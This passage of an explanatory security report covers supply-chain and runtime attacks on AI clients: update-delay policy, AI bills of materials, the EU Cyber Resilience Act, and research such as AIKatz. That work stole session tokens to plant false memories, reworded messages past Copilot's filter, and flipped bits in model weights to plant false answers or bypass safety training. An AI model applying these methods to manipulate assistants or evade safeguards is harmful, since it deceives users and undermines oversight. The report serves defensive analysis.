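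A public fix can also show attackers where the vulnerability is, and LiteLLM warns that AI agents can help them work this out before users have had time to update. In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry where it releases fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. This helps organisations with access but leaves everyone else vulnerable for longer, although attackers also have less information until the fix is public.

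A delay can even lead people to install a version with a known fault. On 4 July 2026 LiteLLM released the version that caused the caching problem, and on 10 July it released a fix. An installer with a seven-day delay would have allowed the faulty version from 11 July, a day after the fix came out, but would have blocked the fix until 17 July. Registries remove malicious releases but usually leave faulty ones in place, so a delay gives much less protection against ordinary mistakes.

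The sensible policy is to delay updates by default and make exceptions for urgent security fixes. An exception needs some evidence that the fix is genuine, because an attacker who has taken over a project can call a malicious release a security update. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October had owner-level access and could probably have published a convincing security notice alongside a malicious release. Before skipping the delay, a team could look for confirmation from someone outside the project and read what changed. That takes one person perhaps an hour, which is reasonable for the few fixes that can't wait.

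### Bills of materials for AI

When a malicious release gets through, defenders need to find out where it went. A bill of materials for AI lists models, datasets and software packages, and may describe how each model was trained. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for these lists, both now have fields for models and data.

In October a company could have used such a list to find which of its products contained litellm 1.107.0, including those that installed it only because another package needed it. Companies had to act quickly because the attacker was already trying stolen logins that afternoon, so a list updated by hand once a month would have been no use.

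Bills of materials also tend to describe finished products, but several of these attacks hit developers' machines. A bill of materials for ChatGPT would not have recorded what was installed on two OpenAI employees' devices. A list of packages would not normally show that malware had added a hook to a coding assistant's settings.

For AI systems, the most useful addition might be a list of the small files that affect how a model behaves, such as tokenizers, chat templates and gateway add-ons. If the list included each file's hash, an operator could notice when one changed. The list could also link each model to the exact training software that produced it.

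### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is turning some of these practices into legal duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to keep a machine-readable bill of materials, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, and they don't have to publish it. A list that meets this minimum could omit a package like litellm when another package brings it in, as often happened in March.

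The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and include products that were already on sale. A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three stages:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
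|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

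The October attack on LiteLLM came less than six weeks after these duties began. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC, so if the Act applied, the early warning was due by about the same time the next day. The company had published a notice by the evening of the attack, but the attacker had by then spent hours testing stolen logins. A 24-hour deadline can help authorities warn other organisations, but it is too slow to protect the first victims' credentials.

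Whether the Act applies to an AI component depends partly on how its developers make money. It covers software supplied as part of a business, but not free code that volunteers publish non-commercially. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. LiteLLM's developers give away the main software but also sell an enterprise version, so they may not be exempt. AI desktop clients from commercial companies fit the Act's definition more easily, as do any remote services the clients need to work.

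OpenAI's two incidents happened before the reporting duties began. A similar case today might have to be reported even if nobody found an altered app. The Act counts an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in a product or on its users' systems, and someone who steals a company's signing certificates might be able to cause this.

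## What can be done to a running AI client

Signatures, provenance records and update delays protect software before it runs. Malware that still reaches a user's machine, perhaps through a compromised package, can interfere with an AI client while it is running, even if the client's files are exactly as its maker shipped them.

An attacker could read secrets from a running AI client's memory. They could also write to that memory, or redirect the program's functions through their own code. They could make the client load foreign code when it starts. If the model runs on the same machine, they could corrupt the model's weights in memory. The evidence for these four attacks differs a lot, and a demonstration of one doesn't show that another works.

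### Reading secrets from memory

In November 2025 the security company Lumia published a way to get into people's AI accounts through their desktop apps. In *AIKatz*, Kupchik (2025) tested it on the Windows apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack assumes that malware is already running under the victim's user account.

All three apps are essentially websites in their own windows, built on Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Google Chrome. ChatGPT and Claude use it through Electron, a kit for turning web pages into desktop apps, and Copilot uses it through a similar Microsoft product. Like Chrome, each app splits its work among several processes, which are separate programs with their own memory. One draws the page, another handles the network and another manages storage. Chromium protects some of these better than others. Kupchik found that the storage process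 blocked other programs from reading its memory, but the network process had few restrictions.

That matters because the app has to send a session token, a secret proving that the user has already logged in, with its requests. A browser requires a password or PIN before it fills in a saved card number, but session tokens have no such protection. Useful tokens are also easier to find in a dedicated AI app than in an ordinary browser, which holds tokens for many websites. The AI app connects to only one service, so nearly any token in its memory is useful to an attacker.

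The token let Kupchik contact the service directly and act as the user. Downloading old conversations was the least noticeable use because it changed nothing. An attacker could also delete conversations as soon as the user started them, or fill them with junk until they reached the service's length limit. The Copilot app could expose tokens for the company's shared files as well.

Kupchik could also change how the assistant behaved by sending it extra messages in the user's name. One message made Copilot say the opposite of what the user asked for. The user would not have seen the message, because the app loads a conversation's history only when it opens. Copilot was a difficult target because it ended any conversation that didn't sound like business, so Kupchik had to reword the message to sound like business.

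ChatGPT and Claude resisted this attack, apparently by accident. In both services, each message records which message came before it. The user's app doesn't know about the attacker's message, so it attaches the user's next question to the last message it does know about:

```
Question 1 → Answer 1 ─┬─ Attacker's message → Answer   (left behind)
                       └─ Question 2 → Answer 2         (what the user sees)
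```

Kupchik avoided this by using the memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to the next. Kupchik added a message asking the assistant to remember something, then replaced that message with the user's original one. The conversation looked normal again, but the false memory stayed in the account. Deleting the malware or reinstalling the app would not remove the memory, because it is stored on the provider's servers. Kupchik doesn't report how reliably the models acted on such memories.

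AIKatz only reads a running AI client's memory, from which it takes a token. It does not show that malware can rewrite the client, although it is sometimes cited as proof of this. Every change in the assistant's behaviour came afterwards, through ordinary requests to the service. An attacker who obtained the token in some other way could have made the same changes.

In *The Space Race*, Lumia's next study, Magid and Kupchik (2026) read a token from the memory of Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. They also found that the Mac version displayed a web page containing the user's token to anyone on the same network. Either token let them communicate with the model as the user. Google fixed the network leak in January 2026.

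A stolen token can do more harm in a code editor, where the assistant can act on files. Magid and Kupchik describe a scenario in which an attacker uses the token to make Antigravity delete or encrypt the user's files. To security software, the damage would appear to come from a trusted program rather than the malware. They do not report carrying out this attack.

As a defence, Kupchik suggests tightening the permissions on the app's processes, which in a test stopped another program from reading ChatGPT's memory. Users would have to do this themselves, since none of the three companies treated the attack as a flaw in its app.

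Besides tokens, a running client's memory can hold decrypted models. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE keeps up to date, describes how researchers at Skyld copied the models inside Google Photos. The app stored some of them encrypted but had to decrypt them before use, and the researchers intercepted the decrypted files as the app loaded them. Copying a model doesn't alter it, but a copy can help an attacker design images that fool the original.

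### Writing to memory and redirecting functions

A program uses functions to do things such as receive data from the network and display text. Malware that can write to the program's memory can redirect one of these functions so that the attacker's code runs first. That code changes the data and then calls the original function, so everything else keeps working.

Banking malware did this to web browsers long before AI clients existed. Zeus, which appeared in 2007, redirected the functions that browsers used to send and receive web pages. These functions handled pages after the browser had decrypted them, so Zeus could add a box asking for a PIN to a bank's genuine login page. Later malware changed the destination of a transfer after the customer had logged in, then hid the loss by altering the correct balance that the bank had sent.

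The same technique could change a word in an assistant's answer, or replace a tool call just before the client carries it out. But answers usually arrive a few words at a time, so code that looks for a phrase may have to piece it together first. An update to the client can also move or rename the functions the attacker wants to redirect.

No one seems to have published a demonstration of malware doing this to an AI client. This absence is only weak evidence that the attack would be hard, because browsers have faced such attacks for years and the main desktop apps contain a browser. Attackers may have had easier ways to get what they wanted.

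The closest example is a defensive tool described in jedi.be's *Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level*, a library that redirects the functions Claude Code uses to open and read files. When Claude Code reads an instruction file, the library checks the text for signs of an attack and, if it finds any, adds a warning at the top of the text the model receives, without changing the file on disk. An attacker could use the same method to add an instruction or remove a prohibition.

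Anthropic ships the native Mac version of Claude Code with the hardened runtime, a protection that made macOS ignore the request to load the outside library. To get around this, the developer had to copy the program and re-sign the copy with a permission that Anthropic had left out, and must repeat this after every update. The redirection happened in memory, but the re-signed copy on disk no longer had Anthropic's signature.

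Electron apps also have a debugging mode, which lets developers inspect and control an app's windows. jedi.be's *Automating Claude Desktop via Chrome DevTools Protocol* explains that code can use this mode to copy Claude's answers as they appear and to click through permission prompts automatically. The same access should also let code change an answer on the screen. The post presents this as a convenience and doesn't test it as an attack. Malware would first have to start the app in debugging mode.

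### Loading foreign code at start

Malware can run inside an AI client without breaking into the running process if the client itself loads the attacker's code. Kupchik noticed that Claude's Windows app kept trying to load a library that was not on the machine. Each time, Windows searched a list of folders for it. Kupchik made a library with the same name and put it in one of those folders, and the app loaded it.

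The request came from Intel's graphics driver, which Anthropic neither wrote nor shipped. The client inherited the weakness because Electron uses the driver to draw its windows. Intel had received a report of the same problem in December 2023 and had not set a date for a fix when Kupchik published.

Unlike the token theft, this attack can affect another user of the same computer. If the machine is set up so that the list includes a folder two people can both write to, malware running as one of them could get its code into the other's copy of Claude. Kupchik showed that the library loaded but did not show that it changed an answer. Code inside the process could still redirect functions, as Zeus did.

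Trail of Bits' *Subverting code integrity checks to locally backdoor Signal, 1Password, Slack, and more* (2025) describes another method of attack, which uses a weakness in Electron itself. Electron's two optional checks against tampering did not cover a file called a heap snapshot. One check confirms that the app's code is identical to what the developer packaged, and the other stops the app from loading code from anywhere else.

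Electron apps are written largely in JavaScript, and the engine that runs it takes time to set up. To start faster, the app loads a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the engine's memory with its basic functions ready to use. Electron's developers had treated this file as data, but an attacker can add code to one of the basic functions in a snapshot, and that code runs as soon as the app uses the function.

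Trail of Bits used altered snapshots to put backdoors in Slack, 1Password and Signal, even though all three had Electron's checks turned on. One backdoor recorded what a Slack user typed. The operating system's signature check did not stop the altered file either. Trail of Bits did not test an AI client, and whether one was vulnerable would have depended on its settings and Electron version.

Electron's developers fixed the flaw soon after the report. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55305* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, rates it 6.1 out of 10, or medium severity. The entry also describes apps that hadn't turned on both checks as unaffected, but only because they had no complete set of checks to bypass. According to Trail of Bits, most Electron apps leave the checks off.

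People already hide malware in Electron apps. Trail of Bits mentions Loki C2, a tool for controlling hacked machines from inside altered copies of trusted programs, including Cursor and VS Code. It runs inside these programs to evade security software, since the running program looks familiar. Trail of Bits doesn't describe Loki C2 changing the answers Cursor's assistant gives.

The extra library and the altered snapshot both leave evidence on disk. Comparing every file in the app with the maker's copy would reveal the altered snapshot but could miss a library stored elsewhere on the machine.

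### Flipping bits in a model's weights

An attack called Rowhammer can change data in memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows packed close together. If a program accesses one row enough times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows until a bit flips.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They could flip eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested. The attacker had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. They attacked five image-recognition models, not language models.

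One flip could ruin a model if it hit the right bit. The models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary values, these combine as follows:

```
weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + f)
```

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In the experiments, a flip of this kind cut the models' accuracy to about 0.1%, from starting values between 57% and 80%. Flips in the fraction made almost no difference. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

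Language models can be just as fragile. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single well-chosen bit flip can reduce their accuracy to nearly zero. But users soon stop trusting a model that gets everything wrong, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to deception. *SilentStriker* (2025) used about 50 flips to make the answers much worse while keeping the writing fluent. It also cites an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, that got past models' safety training with fewer than 25 flips.

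In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters give particular false answers. Their program looks for a bit in the model whose flip would make the false answer more likely without much harm to the model's other abilities, flips it, and repeats. Between 3 and 14 flips were enough to make each model wrong about both the first US president and the highest mountain.

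Plausible falsehoods were easier to plant. Three flips made the model Qwen3-8B name Chimborazo instead of Everest, and it still scored 83% on a set of maths problems afterwards. Making it say "Mount Anon" took 14 flips, and it then scored 61% on the maths problems.

These results are better evidence about the models than about the danger to a working system. Guo and colleagues searched for the bits on A100 cards but hammered the memory on a separate machine, with a 2012 Intel processor and 8 GB of an older type of memory. They also tested a newer memory module. An eight-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up about 16 GB, so the experiment did not closely reproduce an attack on a complete model in normal use.

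Flipped bits can also change the software that runs a model. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used them to corrupt the tables that control which parts of an A6000 graphics card's memory each program can reach, which let the attacker read and write all of the card's memory. The researchers then changed one instruction in NVIDIA's maths library while it was in memory. This cut the accuracy of five image models to about 0.1% and changed their speed by less than 7%. The attack rewrote AI software as it ran, but the target was inference software on a shared card, not an AI client.

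*JITterFlip* (2026) showed that flipping a single bit in ordinary memory can alter code that the inference software has generated for itself. Depending on which bit was flipped, the four models tested either got worse at predicting text or took roughly 97 to 125 times as long to return the same answer.

The usual defence is error correction, which repairs a single flipped bit in a small block of memory. On the A6000 it slows AI models by 3% to 10%, so some cloud companies leave it off. It has also become less dependable. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in the 2025 work. With so many flips, some land in the same block, where error correction can't repair them. With error correction on, the researchers still caused a fault about once an hour that stopped the card, and they could still gain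 more control than their program should have had. They did not attack a model this way.

Most AI clients use models on a provider's servers, so using Rowhammer to flip bits in the user's machine would not change the model's weights. Even if the model runs locally, malware running as the same user may be able to replace the model file or write to the inference program's memory, and either is easier than Rowhammer. Rowhammer is more useful to an attacker without that access, such as a stranger renting time on the same graphics card.

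### One false answer by four routes

Suppose a user asks which mountain is the highest, and an attacker wants the answer to be Chimborazo.

An attacker with a stolen token can add a memory containing the false answer to the user's account. The model then gives that answer if the memory overrides what it learned in training. An attacker who redirects a function can let the model correctly answer "Everest" and change the word before it reaches the screen. Foreign code that the client loads at startup can make the same change, and it loads again whenever the client restarts. Flipped bits can make a model on the user's own machine produce the false answer, as they did with Qwen3-8B.

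These four routes should leave different traces. Kupchik documented what the token attack leaves in the chat history, but nobody seems to have compared all four, so much of this table is inferred from how each route works. The table omits the malware's own files, which any of the routes might leave behind.

| Route | On disk | In the running process | In the account | In the provider's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
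| Stolen token | No change to the client | Another program briefly reads its memory | The false memory, and perhaps a replaced message | The attacker's requests and the false answer |
| Redirected function | No change to the client | Altered code until the client closes | "Everest" | "Everest" |
| Foreign code at start | An extra library or altered snapshot | The attacker's code after every start | "Everest" | "Everest" |
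| Flipped bits in a local model | Correct weights, but the false answer in any saved chat | Altered weights until the model reloads | Nothing | Nothing |

The account is the easiest place for a user to look. If the desktop app shows "Chimborazo" but the same conversation on a phone shows "Everest", something on the desktop machine has changed the answer. If both show "Chimborazo", the user can check the list of saved memories. In ChatGPT and Claude, a replaced message also has small controls for switching between its versions, but few people would think to look for them.

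This comparison can mislead if the attacker changes the question instead of the answer. Code inside the client could add an instruction to the question before sending it, and the false answer would then appear on every device and in the provider's logs. The saved conversation might show the added instruction.

The provider's logs are most useful against a stolen token, because they should contain requests that the user's app never made. These requests could still be hard to pick out, because malware can send them from the victim's machine, with a valid token and the usual network address. Magid and Kupchik see no sure way to detect the theft on the machine. They recommend monitoring traffic to AI services, and their company sells such monitoring.

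A restart would help with some of these attacks. Closing the client ends the redirection of a function, unless the malware is still there to redirect it again. Foreign code returns at the next start, and a false memory is unaffected. Flipped bits disappear when the inference software loads a fresh copy of the weights, so someone who suspects a local model can check the hash of the weights file, reload the model and ask the question again.

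## Does memory manipulation need separate treatment?

Runtime memory manipulation might need its own defences, entry in threat catalogues or rules, because it lets malware change a running AI client without touching the client's files. But the malware must already be on the user's machine, and many security engineers think an application can do little to protect itself by then.

This disagreement stems from the question of whether an operating system protects one program from another run by the same user (the same-user boundary). Phones isolate apps from each other by default, but desktop computers isolate them much less, partly because debuggers, screen readers and security tools need to inspect other programs.

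### What the companies told Lumia

Kupchik reported the theft of session tokens from memory to Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Kupchik, all three treated the report as "informational" and none promised a fix.

Microsoft replied that the malware crossed no security boundary because it ran as the same user, in the same logon session, as the app it attacked. The company offered to look again if Kupchik could show otherwise. A person who sorts reports for Anthropic's bug-bounty programme on HackerOne immediately closed the report because local attacks were not of interest. That is weak evidence of what Anthropic's own engineers think. OpenAI was interested at first, but later concluded that if most applications have this weakness, including the major browsers, the cause may lie in the design of Windows and Microsoft should deal with it.

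Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave nobody responsible. OpenAI thinks Windows should change, and Microsoft thinks Windows is working as intended.

### The case against

The *Chrome Security FAQ* gives the fullest defence of these replies. It is published by the developers of Chromium, the browser software inside all three apps, and it excludes attacks by anyone who can run software as the user from Chrome's threat model. Such an attacker can replace the browser's files, change its settings and read all the user's data, so "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense". The same reasoning covers attackers who redirect the browser's functions or plant a library for it to load, and remote attackers who have infected the machine.

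One view is that effort is better spent on keeping malware out than on protecting an AI client's memory, because malware with the same permissions as the client can try to remove any protection the client sets up for itself. For example, if the client checked its memory for changes every second, the malware could switch off the check or replace the client's shortcut with one that opens a fake client.

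The policy also consistently depends on whether an attacker gains new power. If hidden text on a web page makes Chrome's AI features take a harmful action, Chromium may treat that as a security flaw, because the page starts with no authority over the user's computer. Chromium would not treat the same action as a flaw if malware on the machine caused it, because the malware already has the user's authority.

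The attack record also supports this side, since it includes several cases of edited settings files but no known case of malware rewriting an AI client's memory.

### Four arguments for separate treatment

People who want separate treatment can reply that an AI client is more dangerous in an attacker's control than most programs are. However, some of their four main arguments are actually about stolen tokens.

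Wiping an infected laptop does not remove any false memories from the user's AI account, where they can keep affecting answers on every device. Malware that only changes words on the screen does less lasting harm, because its effect ends when someone cleans the machine. False memories are a serious problem, but the problem comes from access to the account, however the attacker got it.

The user may also see a different conversation from the one the model has. An attacker with a stolen token can cause this mismatch only until the user reopens the conversation. Code inside the client can maintain it by altering the conversation every time it loads. This requires control of the client, which an attacker could also get by changing the client's files.

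The third argument is about permissions. MITRE notes in its ATLAS catalogue that companies may give agents access to data their users can't open directly. Malware that controls such an agent might reach data it could not get from the user's account alone. The claim that malware can already do whatever the user can do misses this, because it assumes that the assistant can do no more than the user. However, a stolen token or an edited settings file could often give malware the same access.

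On a Mac, however, malware can gain permissions by getting inside another program. macOS asks the user before an app can record the screen, use the microphone or read certain folders, and it stores the answer separately for each app. An assistant that operates the computer needs several of these permissions. Malware running as the same user may have none of them, but code inside the assistant can use the assistant's. The main argument against separate treatment, that the malware gains nothing new, therefore fails in this case.

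Finally, checks of files on disk don't detect changes made only in memory. If an answer is changed just before the client displays it, the provider's logs show no trace of the change either, though they would record requests made with a stolen token. Memory manipulation does cause this difficulty, but the difficulty isn't new, since security software has long looked for programs that put code into other programs.

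Two of the arguments therefore partly hold. Code inside a client can use the client's permissions, and it can change an answer without leaving evidence in the files or logs. Both arguments also apply to other sensitive programs, such as password managers and video-calling apps.

### How far systems separate a user's programs

Microsoft publishes a list of the security boundaries in Windows. It normally fixes a flaw between major versions only if the flaw is serious enough and breaks a boundary or a security feature that Microsoft has promised to maintain. One boundary on the list is meant to stop an "unauthorized" program from accessing or tampering with another program's code and data.

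AIKatz doesn't break that rule, because Windows normally authorises access between programs that the same user runs at the same privilege level. The Microsoft Edge team's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains that an ordinary program can run its own code inside another program at the same level or a lower one. The boundaries between users and between logon sessions are much firmer.

The team adds that most desktop systems separate programs very loosely. That is fair to Windows and to traditional Linux, but less so to current versions of macOS:

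| System | Can one program reach another's memory if the same user runs both? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Usually yes, at the same privilege level or a lower one | Reading tokens and changing code in many clients |
| macOS | Usually no, and the hardened runtime normally keeps out even administrators | Running an altered copy of the client, or using exceptions its maker has allowed |
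| Linux | Traditionally yes, but Ubuntu and some others normally let a program inspect only programs it started | Starting the client with an extra library |

The last column shows why memory rules alone give little protection. Malware that can't access a running client's memory may still be able to close the client and restart it under its own control. A real same-user boundary would also have to protect the client's files, settings and startup process. Phones come close to this, but doing the same on a desktop system would break many existing programs.

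OpenAI was therefore partly right that the problem lies in Windows, since the same kind of app has better protection on a Mac. But an app's maker can still use the available protections, as Chromium's developers did for the storage process but not the network process.

### Chrome's line in the sand

Google shows that a company can defend against same-user malware without promising to stop it. Chrome on Windows used to protect saved cookies, including session tokens, with a Windows feature that hides them from other users of the machine, but any program running as the same user could have Windows decrypt them.

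In July 2024, Google announced app-bound encryption to stop malware from getting Chrome's cookies decrypted simply by requesting it (Google, 2024). When Chrome encrypts a cookie, a separate service with system-level privileges records which application made the request. When a program later requests decryption, the service checks that it is the same application. Malware now has to obtain system privileges or put code into Chrome, and security software is more likely to notice either.

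Google called this encryption "a clear line in the sand" for how other programs should behave, but not a security boundary, and said that malware with higher privileges could bypass it. The encryption also ties data to one machine, so it doesn't work for some companies' employees, whose browser profiles move with them between computers.

Elastic Security Labs' *Katz and Mouse Game* reports that the change made attackers' work harder, but that the makers of many password-stealing programs found ways around it within months. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome's stored data protection* describes another program that uses a new method. These reports are good evidence that the protection can be bypassed, but they give little reason to think it was useless, because neither measures how many thefts it prevented or how many attacks security software caught because they had become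 more conspicuous.

App-bound encryption alone would not have stopped AIKatz, because it protects only the stored copy of a token. The client still has to decrypt the token to use it, and Kupchik took it from memory.

Microsoft Edge used to decrypt every saved password when it started and keep them all readable in memory until it closed. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft is changing Edge’s plaintext password behavior* (2026) reports that Microsoft first said this was by design, then decided in May 2026 to change it as an extra layer of defence. Malware running as the user might still get the passwords another way, but it would no longer find them all readable in memory.

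Microsoft was firmer about Recall, a Windows feature that saves pictures of the screen for the user to search later. The researcher Alexander Hagenah wrote a tool that waits for the user to unlock Recall and then collects the data. According to Neowin, Hagenah said that the store holding the pictures is secure, but the program that displays them lacks protections against outside code. Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database* reports that Microsoft told Ars Technica this was not "a bypass of a security boundary".

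An AI client has the same problem as Recall. However well it protects a saved conversation, it has to decrypt the text to show it to the user, and the code that displays the text can change it.

### Is it a vulnerability?

"Separate treatment" can mean four things, and different people decide each one. Software companies decide whether to fix memory manipulation as a vulnerability. Maintainers of threat catalogues decide whether to list it. Engineers decide how far to protect their client applications, and governments and standards bodies decide whether to write rules about it.

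The companies usually answer no to the first question. In July 2025 the security company VulnCheck filed entries in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, for two ways to bypass app-bound encryption. It rated one of them 9.3 out of 10 (GCVE, 2025). Chrome's team rejected that entry on 24 July as "Neither filed by Chrome nor a valid security vulnerability". The other entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-34090* (2025), has the same explanation.

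Four months later, Chrome's team published its own entry. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12439* (2025) describes a mistake in app-bound encryption that let a local attacker obtain information from a program's memory. The team rated it medium severity and fixed it in Chrome 142. Chrome's team therefore does not exclude every local attack, and the July rejections may have been partly about who was entitled to file the entries.

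The flaw in Electron's heap snapshots also received a CVE entry, even though the attacker had to be able to change files on the victim's machine. That flaw defeated Electron's own checks against tampering. A workable rule would treat a local attack as a vulnerability when it defeats a protection that the maker has promised. AIKatz would not qualify, because the apps' makers never promised to keep tokens safe from the user's other programs. The July rejections are harder to reconcile with this rule, since they also concerned app-bound encryption.

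Kupchik's planted library could reach another user's programs. Such an attack is a clearer case because Microsoft treats the separation between users as a boundary. But Anthropic was not responsible for fixing Intel's driver.

### Is it a separate category of threat?

After AIKatz, MITRE added several entries to ATLAS that Kupchik describes as based on Lumia's report. One is a tactic, meaning a stage of an attack, and the other four are techniques:

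| New entry in ATLAS | What the attacker does | Matching entry in MITRE's general catalogue? |
|---|---|---|
| Process Discovery | Finds out which AI programs are running | Yes |
| OS Credential Dumping | Extracts passwords or tokens, including from "application memory" | Yes |
| Use Alternate Authentication Material | Uses a stolen token instead of a password | Yes |
| Lateral Movement (tactic) | Moves on to other systems | Yes |
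| Manipulate User LLM Chat History | Edits or deletes messages to hide what happened | No |

Four of the five new entries adapt something already in ATT&CK, the general catalogue of attacks on computer systems. The exception, manipulating chat history, happens in the user's account and not in the client's memory.

None of the five describes writing to a client's memory. The entry on credentials covers only extracting secrets from it. ATLAS has an entry called "Memory", from a few weeks earlier, but it is about the notes an assistant keeps on its user between conversations. The two meanings are likely to be confused, because the attacker in AIKatz read the computer's memory in order to write to the assistant's memory.

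ATT&CK has long had an entry for putting code into another running program. ATLAS could add its own version for AI clients even though no attacks are known, because it also includes techniques rated as merely feasible. But a new entry would be of little use unless it gave defenders information that the general one lacks, such as how a changed tool call can leave the provider with a log of one command while the user's machine runs another.

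The entry on chat history is more useful now. A security team following a general checklist after an infection would replace the stolen token but might not think to look for false memories in the account.

### What engineers can do

A client's maker can make an attack harder without calling it a vulnerability, as the makers of Chrome and Edge have done. The available defences protect against different parts of these attacks.

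**Stricter process permissions** are the easiest defence to add. A client's maker could build in the change that Kupchik tested on ChatGPT, which lets only Windows itself open the app's processes, but this could break crash reporters and other tools that need access. The protection disappears when the app closes, so something has to reapply it at every start. Malware designed to counter this defence could also try to undo it, because the malware runs as the owner of the process and Windows normally lets the owner change the permissions.

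Windows has stronger options. One setting stops a program from loading libraries without an acceptable signature. It would probably have blocked Kupchik's planted library, but it can also block add-ons that people want. Another stops a program from creating new code while it runs. This is a poor fit for AI clients built with Electron, because its JavaScript engine constantly creates code to run faster. Microsoft classes both as extra layers of defence, so it doesn't promise to fix ways around them.

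The hardened runtime on a Mac gives more protection by stopping most outside programs from reading the client's memory or adding libraries to the client. Apple already requires it for notarization. Developers can switch off parts of it, and those whose apps accept plug-ins often have to. It can also block defensive tools, as it did with the one that checked Claude Code's instruction files.

**Device-bound tokens** make a stolen token much less useful. Hackread's *Google Chrome Update Disrupts Infostealer Cookie Theft* reports that Chrome 146 supports them on Windows. The browser creates a secret key in the computer's security hardware, and the website issues short-lived tokens. To get a new one, the browser has to prove it still has the key. A thief who copies a token to another machine can use it only until it expires.

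This protection could be backed by a stronger commitment than most. In May 2026 Microsoft added to its list a feature that keeps secret keys from being copied, even by malware with administrator's rights, and it intends to fix flaws in that feature. But malware doesn't need to copy the key if it can send its requests from the victim's own machine. It could plant a false memory in seconds, long before the token expired. The AI provider would also have to rebuild part of its login system and keep another method for machines without suitable hardware, and attackers could target that method.

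Account activity logs help with harm that outlasts an infection. A useful log would show when each memory was added and from which device, and would let the user undo the addition. It would take up some storage and give the provider another private record to protect. It wouldn't reliably catch malware that acts through the victim's own machine. Notifying the user by phone whenever the assistant saves a memory might work better, if the notifications were infrequent enough that people read them.

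The client could also reload the conversation after each answer, so that any messages an attacker had added with a stolen token would appear on the screen. This adds only one request per turn, but it would not protect against malicious code inside the client, which could hide those messages.

The most ambitious defence is **remote attestation**, in which the user's machine sends the provider a signed statement of what software it is running, and the provider refuses to serve an altered client. Xie and colleagues used the same idea in reverse, to let a client check a gateway. Attestation works less well for a desktop client because the statement usually describes the program as it was when it started, so it doesn't show whether malware has since changed the program's memory.

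Attestation also has the greatest drawbacks. Providers would have to keep a list of approved clients and systems, which could shut out people who use open-source clients or build their own. It makes more sense for a small, high-risk step. A company might require approval from a separate phone or a protected part of the machine before an agent can move money. Malware could still alter what the desktop client displayed, but the approval prompt would show the user the real request.

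If a client's maker could add only two of these defences, it could sensibly choose device-bound tokens and notifications about saved memories. They limit the harm from any stolen token, including one that an attacker got without accessing the client's memory. On Windows, tighter permissions take so little work that they are worth adding, even though malware could be written to remove them.

### Should rules mention it?

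A rule specifically about memory manipulation would be hard to write. It could require AI clients to resist all malware running as the same user, but Chromium's developers say no application can do that. It could instead require particular settings, but these would have to differ for each operating system and would soon be out of date.

General rules already address part of the problem. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software makers to protect data, commands and programs against changes the user hasn't authorised, in proportion to the risk. This applies to browsers and password managers as much as to AI clients. Even without a separate rule on AI, a maker that left available protections switched off might have to explain why.

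Standards could still fill a gap by setting out what users should be able to do after an attack. An auditor can check whether a service lets people see every saved memory, find out when each was added, and log out all their devices at once, which is much easier than checking whether a client would withstand unknown malware. These requirements would help against every kind of token theft.

### What would settle it

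The strongest evidence for separate treatment would be an experiment that compared methods on the same machines. Researchers could try to change an AI client's tool calls by editing its settings, altering its files and rewriting its memory, with ordinary security software and the client's default protections running. If rewriting memory succeeded where the other methods failed, or went unnoticed far more often, the claim that it adds nothing would be wrong. The test would need to cover Windows, macOS and Linux, since results could easily differ between them.

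A known attack would also strengthen the case for separate treatment, especially if the malware already had the user's permissions and still got inside an AI client. That would suggest the client gave it something it lacked. If investigators instead keep finding edited settings files and stolen tokens, companies will have little reason to treat memory manipulation as a separate problem.

After removing password-stealing malware, investigators could also check the victims' AI accounts for memories and messages the victims don't recognise. Even a few hundred cases would help show whether attackers make such changes, and whether false memories deserve more attention.
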